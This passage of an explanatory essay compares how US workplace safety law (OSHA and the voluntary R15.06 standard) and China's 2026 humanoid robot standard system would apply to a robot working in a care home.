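American law relies more on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. No federal workplace standard specifically covers robots, and the main industry standard, R15.06, is voluntary. Inspectors can still use a voluntary standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

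If the care home were in Ohio, it would have to protect its staff from the robot whether or not anyone had modified the robot. This rule is simpler than the European test, and it addresses what has actually changed, the workplace. But the Act doesn't protect residents, who would have to rely on care regulations and the threat of a lawsuit.

Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that China's industry ministry released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it. The system grades a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale, and the robot keeps the same grade wherever it works.

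A humanoid with a level 3 grade would therefore keep that grade after moving from a warehouse to a care home. The grade could help buyers compare robots, but it is a poor guide to safety. A more intelligent robot can attempt more dangerous jobs, and its grade wouldn't show whether it is gentle enough for someone with brittle bones.

Robot Today describes a basic conflict between certifying the robot, as China does, and certifying its use, as the United States does. The contrast is probably less sharp, because the Chinese system also has parts on safety and ethics and on specific uses, including eldercare and household service. That system is a framework for many individual standards, so the care home's duties would depend on what those standards require and whether the government makes them compulsory.
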